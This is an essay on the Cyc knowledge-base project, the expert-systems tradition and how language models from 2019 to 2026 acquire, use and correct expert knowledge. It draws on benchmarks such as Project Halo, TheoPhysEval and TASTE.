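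People fail more gently than expert systems because they have more general knowledge. An engineer faced with an unfamiliar circuit can apply the principles of electronics, imagine the current as water and look for a leak, turn the device off and on, or hit it. According to Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis, coping with unexpected situations requires such general knowledge, along with analogies from distant fields. They meant the hypothesis to supplement the knowledge principle and admitted that they had less evidence for it.

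Better interviews with experts would not have solved this problem. Suppose somebody accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine can still mill large parts but small ones might fall through the hole. A program for scheduling the factory's machines has no rule about this, because the expert never had a reason to think of it.

Lenat thought that a lack of knowledge also kept programs from learning. AM, his program for exploring mathematics, had started with about 100 concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields. Both eventually stalled, and he concluded that he had given them too little knowledge at the start.

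A large knowledge base was also supposed to relieve the acquisition bottleneck. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) point out in *CYC* that engineers often add an item by copying a similar one and editing it, which gets easier as there are more items to copy. They hoped Cyc would eventually do some of the editing. If Cyc contained an analogy between treating an infection and fighting a war, and a rule about sending infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, it could suggest a medical counterpart to the rule and fill in most of the details.

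### The three-stage plan

Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed a research programme in three stages:

1. People write a large, broad knowledge base by hand.
2. Once the program knows enough, it learns faster by reading text and absorbing databases.
3. When it reaches the limits of human knowledge, it learns by doing its own research.

Cyc's planners expected the first stage to take about a decade, 200 person-years and $50 million, and to produce fewer than a million frames, which are records that each describe one concept. The program would then spend a second decade mostly reading, which would give it human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. On that schedule, reading should have overtaken hand-coding between about 1994 and 1997, depending on whether the first decade is counted from the start of the project or from the paper that set out the plan.

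The figure of a million came from three rough estimates. The Cyc team multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, which gives 900,000. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, assumed that people store four lasting memories an hour over the 200,000 hours until adulthood, which gives 800,000. A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words in each of a few languages. The three estimates are close, but each depends on a guess about how to divide knowledge into units, so their agreement is weak evidence.

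Lenat and Feigenbaum claimed only "a moderate basis" for the three-stage programme. The profile *DOUG LENAT* quotes Lenat, who thought Cyc was unlikely to succeed, describing a "2-10% chance" of dramatically affecting how the world works as one worth taking.

### Writing down what everyone knows

The team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking for what the writers had left out. One article explained that industry uses coke, a fuel made from coal, to extract metal from ore. It did not mention that the metal is worth more than the coke and the ore, which is why companies extract it. The team generalized this into a rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than the materials that go into them.

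Another example was a pair of sentences: Napoleon died on St Helena, and Wellington was saddened. A reader infers that Wellington was still alive and heard the news. To account for this inference, the team needed facts about how news of famous people spreads. It then had to explain why people pass on news at all, so it drafted a hierarchy of human goals that included curiosity and self-importance.

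Lenat (1995) gives simpler examples. You have to be awake to eat. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Even children's books rarely mention such things, because stating them would confuse or insult people.

Cyc's engineers had common-sense knowledge themselves, so they did not need a busy specialist to supply it. They had difficulty noticing it, encoding it, and getting through the enormous amount of it.

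Cyc's developers first stored its knowledge in frames. The frame for smelting, for example, listed ore and coke as inputs and blast furnaces as the location. By the late 1980s the developers had moved to a logical language called CycL, because frames could not express statements about what one country hopes another believes.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how the logic works. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. One assertion about this situation is

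daughter(p, d)

which means that *d* is the daughter of *p*. One of the general rules is that people love their children:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, the rule is that any person *x* who has a child *y* loves that child. Another rule is that a daughter is a child. It follows that *p* loves *d*. Other rules are that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people who see an event know who did what, that a loved one's accomplishment makes a person happy, and that happy people smile. Together these rules support the conclusion that *p* is smiling.

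Each rule has exceptions, so the argument supports the conclusion but does not prove it. Cyc collects arguments for and against an answer and generally gives priority to the more specific ones, much as R1 chose a more specific rule over a more general one.

Every assertion also belongs to a context, which is a set of shared assumptions. Cyc can name several Jedi in the *Star Wars* context and answer that there are none in the real-world context, without contradiction. Contexts also reduce repetition, since an assertion in the context for 2023 need not mention the year. When a new assertion contradicts an old one, the software alerts the engineer, who often resolves the conflict by putting the two in different contexts. MYCIN's builders could have used contexts to store the opinions of doctors who disagreed, although somebody would still have had to decide whose opinion applied to a patient.

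The engineers tried to make each assertion as general as possible. They generalized "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts". For 10,000 common types of living thing, they would have needed around a hundred million separate rules such as "no mouse is a moose". Instead, they entered the standard biological classification and one rule saying that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

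### Meaning, use and speed

In 1991 Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, objected that Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to filling in a database, with no account of what the entries meant or how they were used. He thought a statement's meaning depends partly on who is using it, in what situation and for what purpose, and that a program that stored statements but took no part in the activities they described would not understand them.

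Lenat and Feigenbaum's answer, which they had already outlined in 1987, was to build the knowledge base and fix problems as they arose. The team would add a new kind of entry when something proved awkward to represent, and change the representation or the method of inference when a frequent operation was slow. They took the same approach to time, space and belief, which nobody yet knew how to represent well.

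Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings in an encyclopedia article's statement that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. The wings could be short compared with a metre rule, for instance, or short compared with the rest of the bird. The writer meant that they are smaller for the bird's body size than is usual among water birds. The team gave each meaning its own type of entry. Cyc could therefore record the distinction, as Lenat and Feigenbaum expected, but a person who understood the article had to decide which meaning applied.

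How Cyc used its knowledge turned out to matter more than the plan had allowed for. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) thinks Lenat at first saw the main problem as searching for correct inferences. By 1987, however, Lenat and Feigenbaum were arguing that knowledge was the bottleneck and that intelligent behaviour required no sophisticated new way of controlling a program's reasoning.

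CycL could express almost anything, but a general program for reasoning in it was far too slow. Lenat and Marcus write that the team had fallen into a trap by assuming early on that one representation would be enough. To fix this, the team stored knowledge in several forms, each with a fast program for a particular kind of question. One program works out in advance which places contain which others, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without reasoning through every step. Cyc had 20 of these programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023. The team kept the general theorem prover as a last resort until they noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and they switched it off around 2013.

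If Cyc is too slow in a new application, the team shows Cyc's chain of reasoning to human experts and asks how they avoid so many steps. The team thus returned to eliciting knowledge from experts, this time about methods of reasoning. This supports Smith's emphasis on use, though the team found its solution by the trial and error that Lenat and Feigenbaum had recommended. It does not answer Smith's deeper doubt about whether a program can understand statements it only stores and combines.

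### How the forecasts turned out

In 1995 the project moved from MCC to a new company, Cycorp. Lenat's article from that year, *CYC*, reports the project's progress after about a decade, and his 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives later totals. Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu that puts the cost at $200 million for about 30 million assertions.

| | 1987 forecast for the first stage | By 1995 | By 2023 |
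|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Under a million frames | About 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms | Tens of millions of hand-written assertions |
| Labour | About 200 person-years | About 100 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | Not given | About $200 million (Liu) |

The project took about ten times as much labour as forecast and cost about four times as much, without allowing for inflation. Cycorp gives its research and development spending only as "hundreds of millions". The forecast and actual sizes of the knowledge base are harder to compare, because one frame could hold many assertions.

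Cyc did not switch from hand-coding to reading as its main source of knowledge by the expected date. In 2023, people were still writing its assertions individually and checking each one before adding it. Software helped them generalise assertions and spot contradictions.

Hand-coding itself did not slow down. By 1995 the team had written about 10,000 axioms per person-year, or 40 per working day. Liu's figure for the number of assertions gives an average of about 15,000 per person-year by 2023, at less than $7 each. MYCIN had grown far more slowly, though its rules were much more complicated than Cyc assertions such as "horses have heads". Lenat and Feigenbaum seem to have been right to expect a fairly constant rate of hand-coding, but they were wrong to expect learning to accelerate once the knowledge base reached a certain size.

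The plan made it hard to tell when this expectation had failed. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues guessed that, after a few thousand encyclopedia articles, only one new article in ten would require another piece of common sense. They also wrote that if Cyc did not improve other programs, it might still be too small to have passed the "knee of the curve", so a disappointing result could be a reason to keep adding knowledge by hand. Liu concludes that the project failed and that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. The record supports this conclusion for the goal of learning by reading, but it cannot show whether a knowledge base ten times as large would have behaved differently.

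### Project Halo

Few outsiders have measured what Cyc can do. The best-documented test is the pilot for Project Halo, started in 2002 by Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Vulcan hoped eventually to build a "Digital Aristotle" that would answer new questions about science and explain its answers. It hired teams from Cycorp, the American research institute SRI International and the German company Ontoprise, and gave them four months to encode the same 70 pages of a chemistry textbook.

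The pages covered chemical formulas, reactions in water and chemical equilibrium. These topics were part of the syllabus for the Advanced Placement exam, which American school students take to earn university credit. The programs then had to answer 100 new questions in the style of the exam. Because the programs could not read English, the teams spent two weeks translating the questions into formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations were faithful. Three chemistry professors marked the answers and the explanations separately.

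Most of the overall marks the professors gave for correct answers were above 40 per cent. This was comparable to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, close to the human average of 2.82, and better than Vulcan had expected. SRI did best and Cycorp came third, by a small margin. On the multiple-choice questions, Cycorp scored just over 50 per cent and the others about 70. When Cycorp's program could not prove an answer, it tried to eliminate the wrong ones, and it lost marks when more than one answer was left.

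Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others, but the participants found no measurable benefit from the extra knowledge. SRI had a clear lead even in a section that required a little common sense. Cycorp's program took more than 12 hours to finish, while SRI's took five and Ontoprise's took two. Some of Cycorp's explanations ran to more than 16 pages, and trivial steps obscured the chemistry.

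These results count against the idea that broad knowledge makes a new subject easier to encode or reason about. But textbook chemistry is not a strong test of common sense, and SRI also had help from four chemists, who condensed the textbook into 35 pages of terms and laws for its engineers. The other teams relied on knowledge engineers alone, and said afterwards that they would use subject experts if they did it again.

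All three programs failed a question that most chemistry students would find easy, which asked for the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it. The first is the number of oxygen atoms in one molecule, and the second is the number of molecules. The programs contained the relevant knowledge but had no method for comparing the two, so more facts about chemistry would not have helped.

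The participants estimated the cost at about $10,000 a page for each team, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. At that rate, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million. If a person-year cost $100,000, each page took about five weeks of one person's work. The 1985 plan for Cyc had allowed one day for each paragraph of an encyclopedia. The comparison is rough, because the Halo teams also had to make their programs solve problems and explain the answers.

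Vulcan concluded that the cost had to be much lower. It planned a second phase to develop tools that would let scientists encode their own knowledge with little or no help from engineers. The MYCIN group had adopted the same aim in 1973.

### Cyc after language models

By 2023 language models could talk about almost any subject, which Cyc could not. Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough and that it was often too slow. They argued that language models were fluent but unreliable, and proposed five ways to combine the two:

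- Cyc could check a model's statements and reject false ones.
- Cyc could generate millions or billions of common-sense statements for training future models.
- A model could translate English sentences into CycL, for Cyc to correct and add to its knowledge base.
- Cyc could draw new conclusions from a conversation, which the model would express in English.
- Cyc could supply the reasoning and sources behind an answer.

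To test the translation idea, Cycorp's staff asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to translate into CycL a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result amazed them at first, but then they saw that it represented the date, not the person, as touching the object, and that several terms were wrong. They still thought that correcting such a draft might take less effort than having Cyc translate the sentence by itself.

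This proposal would have given Cyc the reading stage of the 1987 plan through a neural network, an approach Cyc's founders had dismissed. Lenat and Feigenbaum had included "If only our neural net were big enough" in their list of vain hopes. The model that might now read for Cyc had become fluent without Cyc's knowledge base.

Lenat and Marcus give no measurements of how well any of the five combinations would work. Their closest practical example is a project with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, that used statistics instead of a language model. The statistics linked genetic mutations to diseases, but many of the links were spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. For example, a mutation might affect a protein and, ten steps later, weaken the bones. The chain often predicted something else that the researchers could check in the patients'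 records, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level.

Lenat died in 2023, and Cycorp has continued as a business. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes an earlier commercial launch through a company called Lucid. One product helped doctors at the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. The developers had to add new information to Cyc's knowledge base to make the product work.

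Cycorp now sells software for hospital operations, supply chains and what it calls an enterprise knowledge layer. Cycorp's *The Next Generation of AI* describes the knowledge layer as a way to collect and maintain employees' "tribal knowledge" before they retire or leave. Cycorp set out to encode common sense, but this product is meant for the original task of knowledge engineering, which was to collect what only a few people know.

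## Language models and expert knowledge, 2019–2026

Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected a program to learn by reading once people had given it enough knowledge by hand. Language models learned from text without that preparation. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. People disagree about whether the success of language models refutes or confirms the ideas behind expert systems.

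### The bitter lesson and the knowledge principle

The case for refutation usually starts from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error. Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that relied on researchers' knowledge of a subject. In his account, researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, so building in knowledge looks like the only way to make progress, and at first it does help. But as computing gets cheaper, the hand-built knowledge stops helping and may even get in the way, and search or learning on a larger scale eventually overtakes it.

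His main examples are games. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

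Sutton doesn't mention expert systems, though R1's rules about cabinets and power supplies look like a good example of built-in knowledge. The opposite reading is that language models prove Feigenbaum right. You On AI Field Guide's *The Knowledge Principle* says bluntly that the models are competent because of how much they have absorbed, so only hand-coding failed. It offers no measurements. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* argues more carefully that Sutton was writing about knowledge that researchers build into their systems, not knowledge in the training data. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs, but language models need text that people have written. On this view, scaling up language models made them more dependent on human knowledge.

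Sutton does not treat language models as a clear victory for his side. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Trask objects in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that this would mean re-running evolution from scratch, and that imitating people saves an extraordinary amount of computation. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel says that imitation and experience complement each other.

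Much of this dispute comes from comparing claims about different things. The knowledge principle is about why a finished program performs well, and the bitter lesson is about how researchers should build one. If a program performs well because of specific knowledge that it learned through massive computation, both are right. They conflict only where computation replaces knowledge. According to Sutton, this happened in chess in 1997, when most of the program's strength came from deep search, which is an inference method. Language models do not replace knowledge with computation, but they do count heavily against Cyc's assumption that hand-coding had to come first.

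### What training on text replaces

Suppose the training text includes the sentence "The leaves turned yellow because the soil was soggy and the roots had no air." Given the words before "air", the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make "air" more probable, and repeats this process for trillions of words. A network can't predict many such sentences well unless its weights capture something about how leaves, soil and roots are related, though no single adjustment stores a rule about houseplants.

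Training a network on existing text avoids elicitation because gardeners had already written down what they knew, for their own reasons. It avoids encoding because nobody has to choose a notation or define "wet". The network learns from context that "soggy" and "waterlogged" mean much the same thing. People still had to put the knowledge into words, but millions of writers had already done so over centuries.

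Language models learn mainly from text, so they can miss expert knowledge that nobody wrote down. A grower who diagnoses overwatering by lifting the pot may never have written about doing so, and no book explains how one of Digital's assembly plants handled incomplete orders. Common sense seems to be a partial exception. Writers rarely state that the dead can't be saddened by news, but they write as if it were true, and a model can learn from that.

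Rare cases are another weakness. According to ICLR Blogposts, almost any large sample of text covers the common patterns but misses many unusual ones. Developers don't know which patterns they have missed, so they fix failures one at a time. This resembles the early history of R1, when a third of the rules went unused in 20 sample orders. ICLR Blogposts also describes selecting training data to suit particular tests as a return to old habits, with developers collecting hundreds of examples of each pattern much as programmers once wrote hundreds of patterns.

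*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes much further, arguing that expert systems could encode only the shallowest layer of expertise, that language models hold the part that if-then rules could never capture, and that the failure of expert systems is 40 years of evidence for this. But MYCIN's rules matched specialists at choosing drugs for meningitis, and Gill found that most early commercial systems fell out of use for managerial reasons. It is also not obvious how a network trained on words could acquire knowledge that people cannot put into words. The best answer is probably that text records what experts decided as well as how they explained it, and a network can learn from the decisions.

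### Learning from what experts say and do

After initial training, developers usually train a model further on a smaller set of examples of good answers. Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, call the supply of expert examples one of the core bottlenecks at this stage. They cite a 2023 experiment in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples worked about as well as tens of thousands from crowd workers. Experts who write such examples alone tend to skip the steps they find obvious.

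Zou and Xu propose bringing back the knowledge engineer, who talks with the expert, challenges the expert's judgements and asks what would have changed them. In the 1980s an engineer would have turned the transcript into rules, but Zou and Xu keep the reasoning in ordinary language and use it as training data. They report that an hour of conversation yields 10 to 20 usable samples.

A test of the method on judgements about fiction compared 20 samples from conversations with 20 that the same expert wrote alone. Three language models rated every sample on five qualities, for a total of 600 ratings. The conversations averaged 4.80 for how natural the reasoning was, and the written samples 1.30. The written samples were significantly denser in information. Differences in completeness and in the discussion of alternatives could have been due to chance.

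The large difference in naturalness is not very informative, since a transcript of somebody thinking aloud will nearly always sound more natural than an essay. The two authors also served as the engineer and the expert. The experiment compared ratings of the samples, not models trained on them, so it doesn't show which set would teach a model more.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to infer experts' methods without relying on their explanations. They used 700 conversations between maths tutors and young pupils, each ending in a pupil's mistake. An earlier research team had collected a novice tutor's reply to each mistake and asked an expert teacher for a better one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used conversations with both kinds of reply to write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. Cho, Funk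 and colleagues compared these steps with a three-step procedure that the earlier team had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

The differences between replies can be subtle. When a pupil answers 99 to 6 × 9 + 2, one reply in the study works through the whole sum and gives the answer, 56, while another asks the pupil to look again and work out 6 times 9 first.

Cho and colleagues tested the guidance on GPT-4o itself and on 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths. They divided these people into five groups of 85 to 99 and gave each group different guidance or none. GPT-4o scored the replies for how useful and caring they were and how human they sounded, and the researchers compared a sample of its scores with those of experienced tutors. In both tests, the guidance inferred from the conversations led to better replies than the guidance from the interviews.

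This result supports Michie's old argument that experts' decisions are a better source than their explanations. The method also removes one of the main burdens of rule induction. Quinlan had to invent 49 attributes before ID3 could learn anything about chess, but GPT-4o worked directly from the conversations. The gain was narrower than the paper's title suggests. The researchers found that the guidance mainly captured how experts communicated. They measured the quality of the replies, not whether pupils learned more, and the model that wrote the guidance also scored the replies. Someone still had to ask experts for several hundred replies.

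### Models that write rules

Other researchers use language models to fill a conventional knowledge base. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) have a model produce facts in Prolog, a programming language with a built-in backward-chaining inference engine. A user enters a topic, such as the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. The program prompts the model for related concepts and the relations between them, then repeats this for each new concept until it reaches a set depth. A person can read and correct the resulting file.

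They checked 250 of the facts and found 99.2 per cent correct. To allow for the luck of the sample, they calculated a lower limit for the true proportion, with 95 per cent confidence:

0.992 − √(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 250)) = 0.906

This is an impressive result for encoding, which had been slow and costly in Project Halo. But the experiment measures only whether the facts in the file are true, not whether any are missing, and missing rules caused R1's worst problems. Facts about who wrote what are also easy to find in print, so the experiment provides little evidence about fields where the knowledge is hard to find in print.

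*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) applies the same division of labour to grammar. Trained linguists used to write the rules by hand, which limited how far the approach could scale. Here a language model drafts the rules, an inference engine checks them, and a person provides "direction and quality judgment". The paper presents this as a way for formal rules to escape the bitter lesson, because the model and the engine both improve with more computation.

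In Allen's *Elenchus* (2026), the expert keeps more control. She makes a set of assertions and denials about a subject, and a language model looks for combinations that cannot stand together. Suppose the grower takes this position:

- She asserts A, that any pot without a drainage hole needs replacing.
- She asserts B, that self-watering pots have no drainage hole.
- She denies C, that self-watering pots need replacing.

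The model generates the objection that anyone who accepts A and B can't consistently deny C. Allen calls this a tension and writes it as A, B |~ C. The grower can reject the objection, which leaves the knowledge base unchanged. If she accepts it, she has to withdraw or refine something, and would probably limit A to pots without a reservoir. The program then stores the inference from A and B to C, with a record of the exchange that produced it.

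SALT could prompt an expert for a missing fix but not for a constraint she had never mentioned. A language model can draw on its training text to raise issues that nobody has entered in the knowledge base. The expert can reject contradictions the model flags by mistake, but she can't protect the knowledge base from those it fails to flag.

Allen tried the method on PROV-O, a web standard for recording where data came from. A single session brought out tensions that matched design decisions PROV-O's developers had documented. This is encouraging, but the documents are public, so the model's training text may already have included these arguments. A subject that no one has written about would be a harder test.

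### Calculation and judgement

The best models now equal or surpass specialists on published knowledge. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from experts in different areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less. One concerns a kind of black hole in four dimensions, and a published paper had already solved the five-dimensional version. The solver has to find or remember the method, adapt the equations and solve them numerically, which took one of that paper's authors about a day.

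Five models attempted all the problems, once with web search and once without:

| Model | Solved with web search, out of 50 | Solved without web search, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra answered 49 problems correctly, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the experts looked more closely, they found subtle errors in their own solutions.

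Removing web search made little difference, so the models evidently held much of the physics literature in their weights. This fits Feigenbaum's knowledge principle. But with web search, all five models could consult the same papers, and their scores still ranged from 21 to 49, a gap that access to written knowledge cannot explain. On the black hole problem, for example, Gemini and GLM used the published formulas for five dimensions but failed to adapt them to four. The stronger models may have learned more about how to adapt a method, which one could count as knowledge, or they may have reasoned better. The principle is hard to test on a language model because the same weights encode both its knowledge and its reasoning, whereas an engineer could change MYCIN's rules without changing its inference engine.

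All these problems had checkable answers, and experts had already decided that the questions were worth asking. Chandra and colleagues think, from experience rather than measurement, that models are weaker at deciding which questions are worth asking. They report that models asked to propose new problems dwell on details a physicist would find uninteresting and are slow to switch to a simpler problem when the original is too hard.

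Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured a similar kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and the scores were at least two points apart out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so 60 per cent is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

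This test measures agreement with experts, whereas the physics problems had correct answers. The experts agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals, less than the 59 per cent among MYCIN's judges. Baig and colleagues raised the figure by keeping only the clearest cases. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have been right.

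Results differ when decisions are scored by their outcomes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate program wrote all the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did better overall than the best expert attempts, reaching the same score with 2.3 times less computing time (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The problems were designed to give quick feedback, so a poor choice did little harm and the model could learn from it.

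Models can also learn judgement from outcomes. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests whether a model can choose the better direction partway through a long task, using the recorded result to determine which was better. Advice from a model trained to make such choices raised another model's success rate from 14.6 to 33.7 per cent. American Express had similarly benefited from records of which borrowers defaulted.

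The models therefore seem to be weak mainly at judgement when they have no result to learn from. *IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that this is a real weakness and not just a difference of opinion with experts. It compares more than 90,000 proposals that six models made from the literature up to 2025 with the research published in 2026. The models covered the same topics as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. When experts rated the work without knowing which proposals came from a model, the models' proposals fell furthest below the published work on chance of success. These ratings are themselves forecasts, however, and publication favours approaches that researchers already like.

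### What experts still supply

When no outcome can show whether an answer is good, someone has to decide what counts as good. Zou and Xu report problems with this at companies that pay people to label fiction for training language models. Project managers with no experience of fiction write the guidelines, and annotators have to choose a character's traits from 20 or 30 fixed labels, such as "scheming" or "doormat", even when none fits. The same encoding problem arose with MYCIN, whose doctors had to wait for a programmer when its vocabulary lacked a term. Zou and Xu base their account on interviews and anecdotes, and they are promoting an alternative.

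Checkable tasks also need expert labour. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each of their eight problems took 30 hours to design and build, and they still had to look for submissions that broke the rules to score higher. ICLR Blogposts cites the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that training models by trial and error takes more knowledge engineering than the original training on text.

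Written procedures have become much easier to use. Cho and colleagues improved GPT-4o's replies by giving it a few steps in plain English, with no new rules or training. With a language model, Digital could have explained in a paragraph how its plants dealt with incomplete orders, which took about 50 rules in R1. But somebody would still have had to discover that the plants had their own way of handling such orders, which McDermott learned only from a manager's complaint.

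Inferring a method from people's decisions could help with such local practice if the firm records those decisions. A tutor's replies are already text, but a grower who lifts a pot leaves no record unless somebody watches her. A firm's records may also show what people did but not the circumstances. King, who built some of the first robots to run their own experiments, still rates people above machines in tacit understanding of laboratory work and in identifying which questions are important (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026).

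### Correcting a model and correcting a rule

If the houseplant program wrongly advises against self-watering pots, a maintainer can find Rule 2, add a condition and rerun the old cases. A language model has no separate rule to edit, because the weights that produce the bad advice also help to produce its other answers.

Garrido-Merchán and Puente describe a language model that, about two weeks after Pope Francis died in 2025, stated that he was alive. In a Prolog file, a person could correct this by changing one fact. With a language model, the quickest remedy is to include the news in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. The correction takes effect at once and anyone can read it, but the model's weights stay the same, so the mistake may return when someone leaves the news out of the prompt.

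Sutton regards this as a basic defect. In his interview with Patel, he said that language models do not change when something unexpected happens, whereas animals learn all the time. Patel replied that a model can notice a mistake partway through a problem and try another approach. Both are right, but the correction in Patel's example lasts only for a single conversation, and maintenance requires corrections that last longer.

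Further training does change the weights, but it needs suitable examples and may alter answers that were already correct, so developers must retest the model on a wide range of questions. Researchers are working on faster methods. A contributor to the online discussion *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* points to Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana released in February 2026 to update a model quickly from a document. If such methods prove reliable, Sutton's objection will apply to how developers have used language models so far, not to the models themselves.

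Individual rules are easy to correct, but XCON's maintainers had to change about half of theirs every year and know which neighbouring rules might override a new one. With language models, training on recent text does some of this maintenance. Once enough people have written about self-watering pots, the next model trained on recent text will probably be able to answer questions about them, even if nobody has reported an error. This works only for public knowledge, so Digital's engineers would still have had to supply the details of each new product before anyone outside the company had heard of it.

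It is also harder to find out why a language model made a mistake. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that these models reliably pass on information that people have justified, but do not hold the justification themselves. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children similarly left out the reason, which is that the drug damages their teeth. A language model can often state such a reason, because textbooks do, but that reason may not be what produced its advice, whereas MYCIN could display the rules it had used.

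Traceability is the main argument for having language models write rules instead of answering directly. In Elenchus, for example, a maintainer can trace every stored inference to the exchange in which the expert accepted it. The drawback is that somebody has to keep the knowledge base up to date, as Digital did with XCON, although a language model could now draft the changes.
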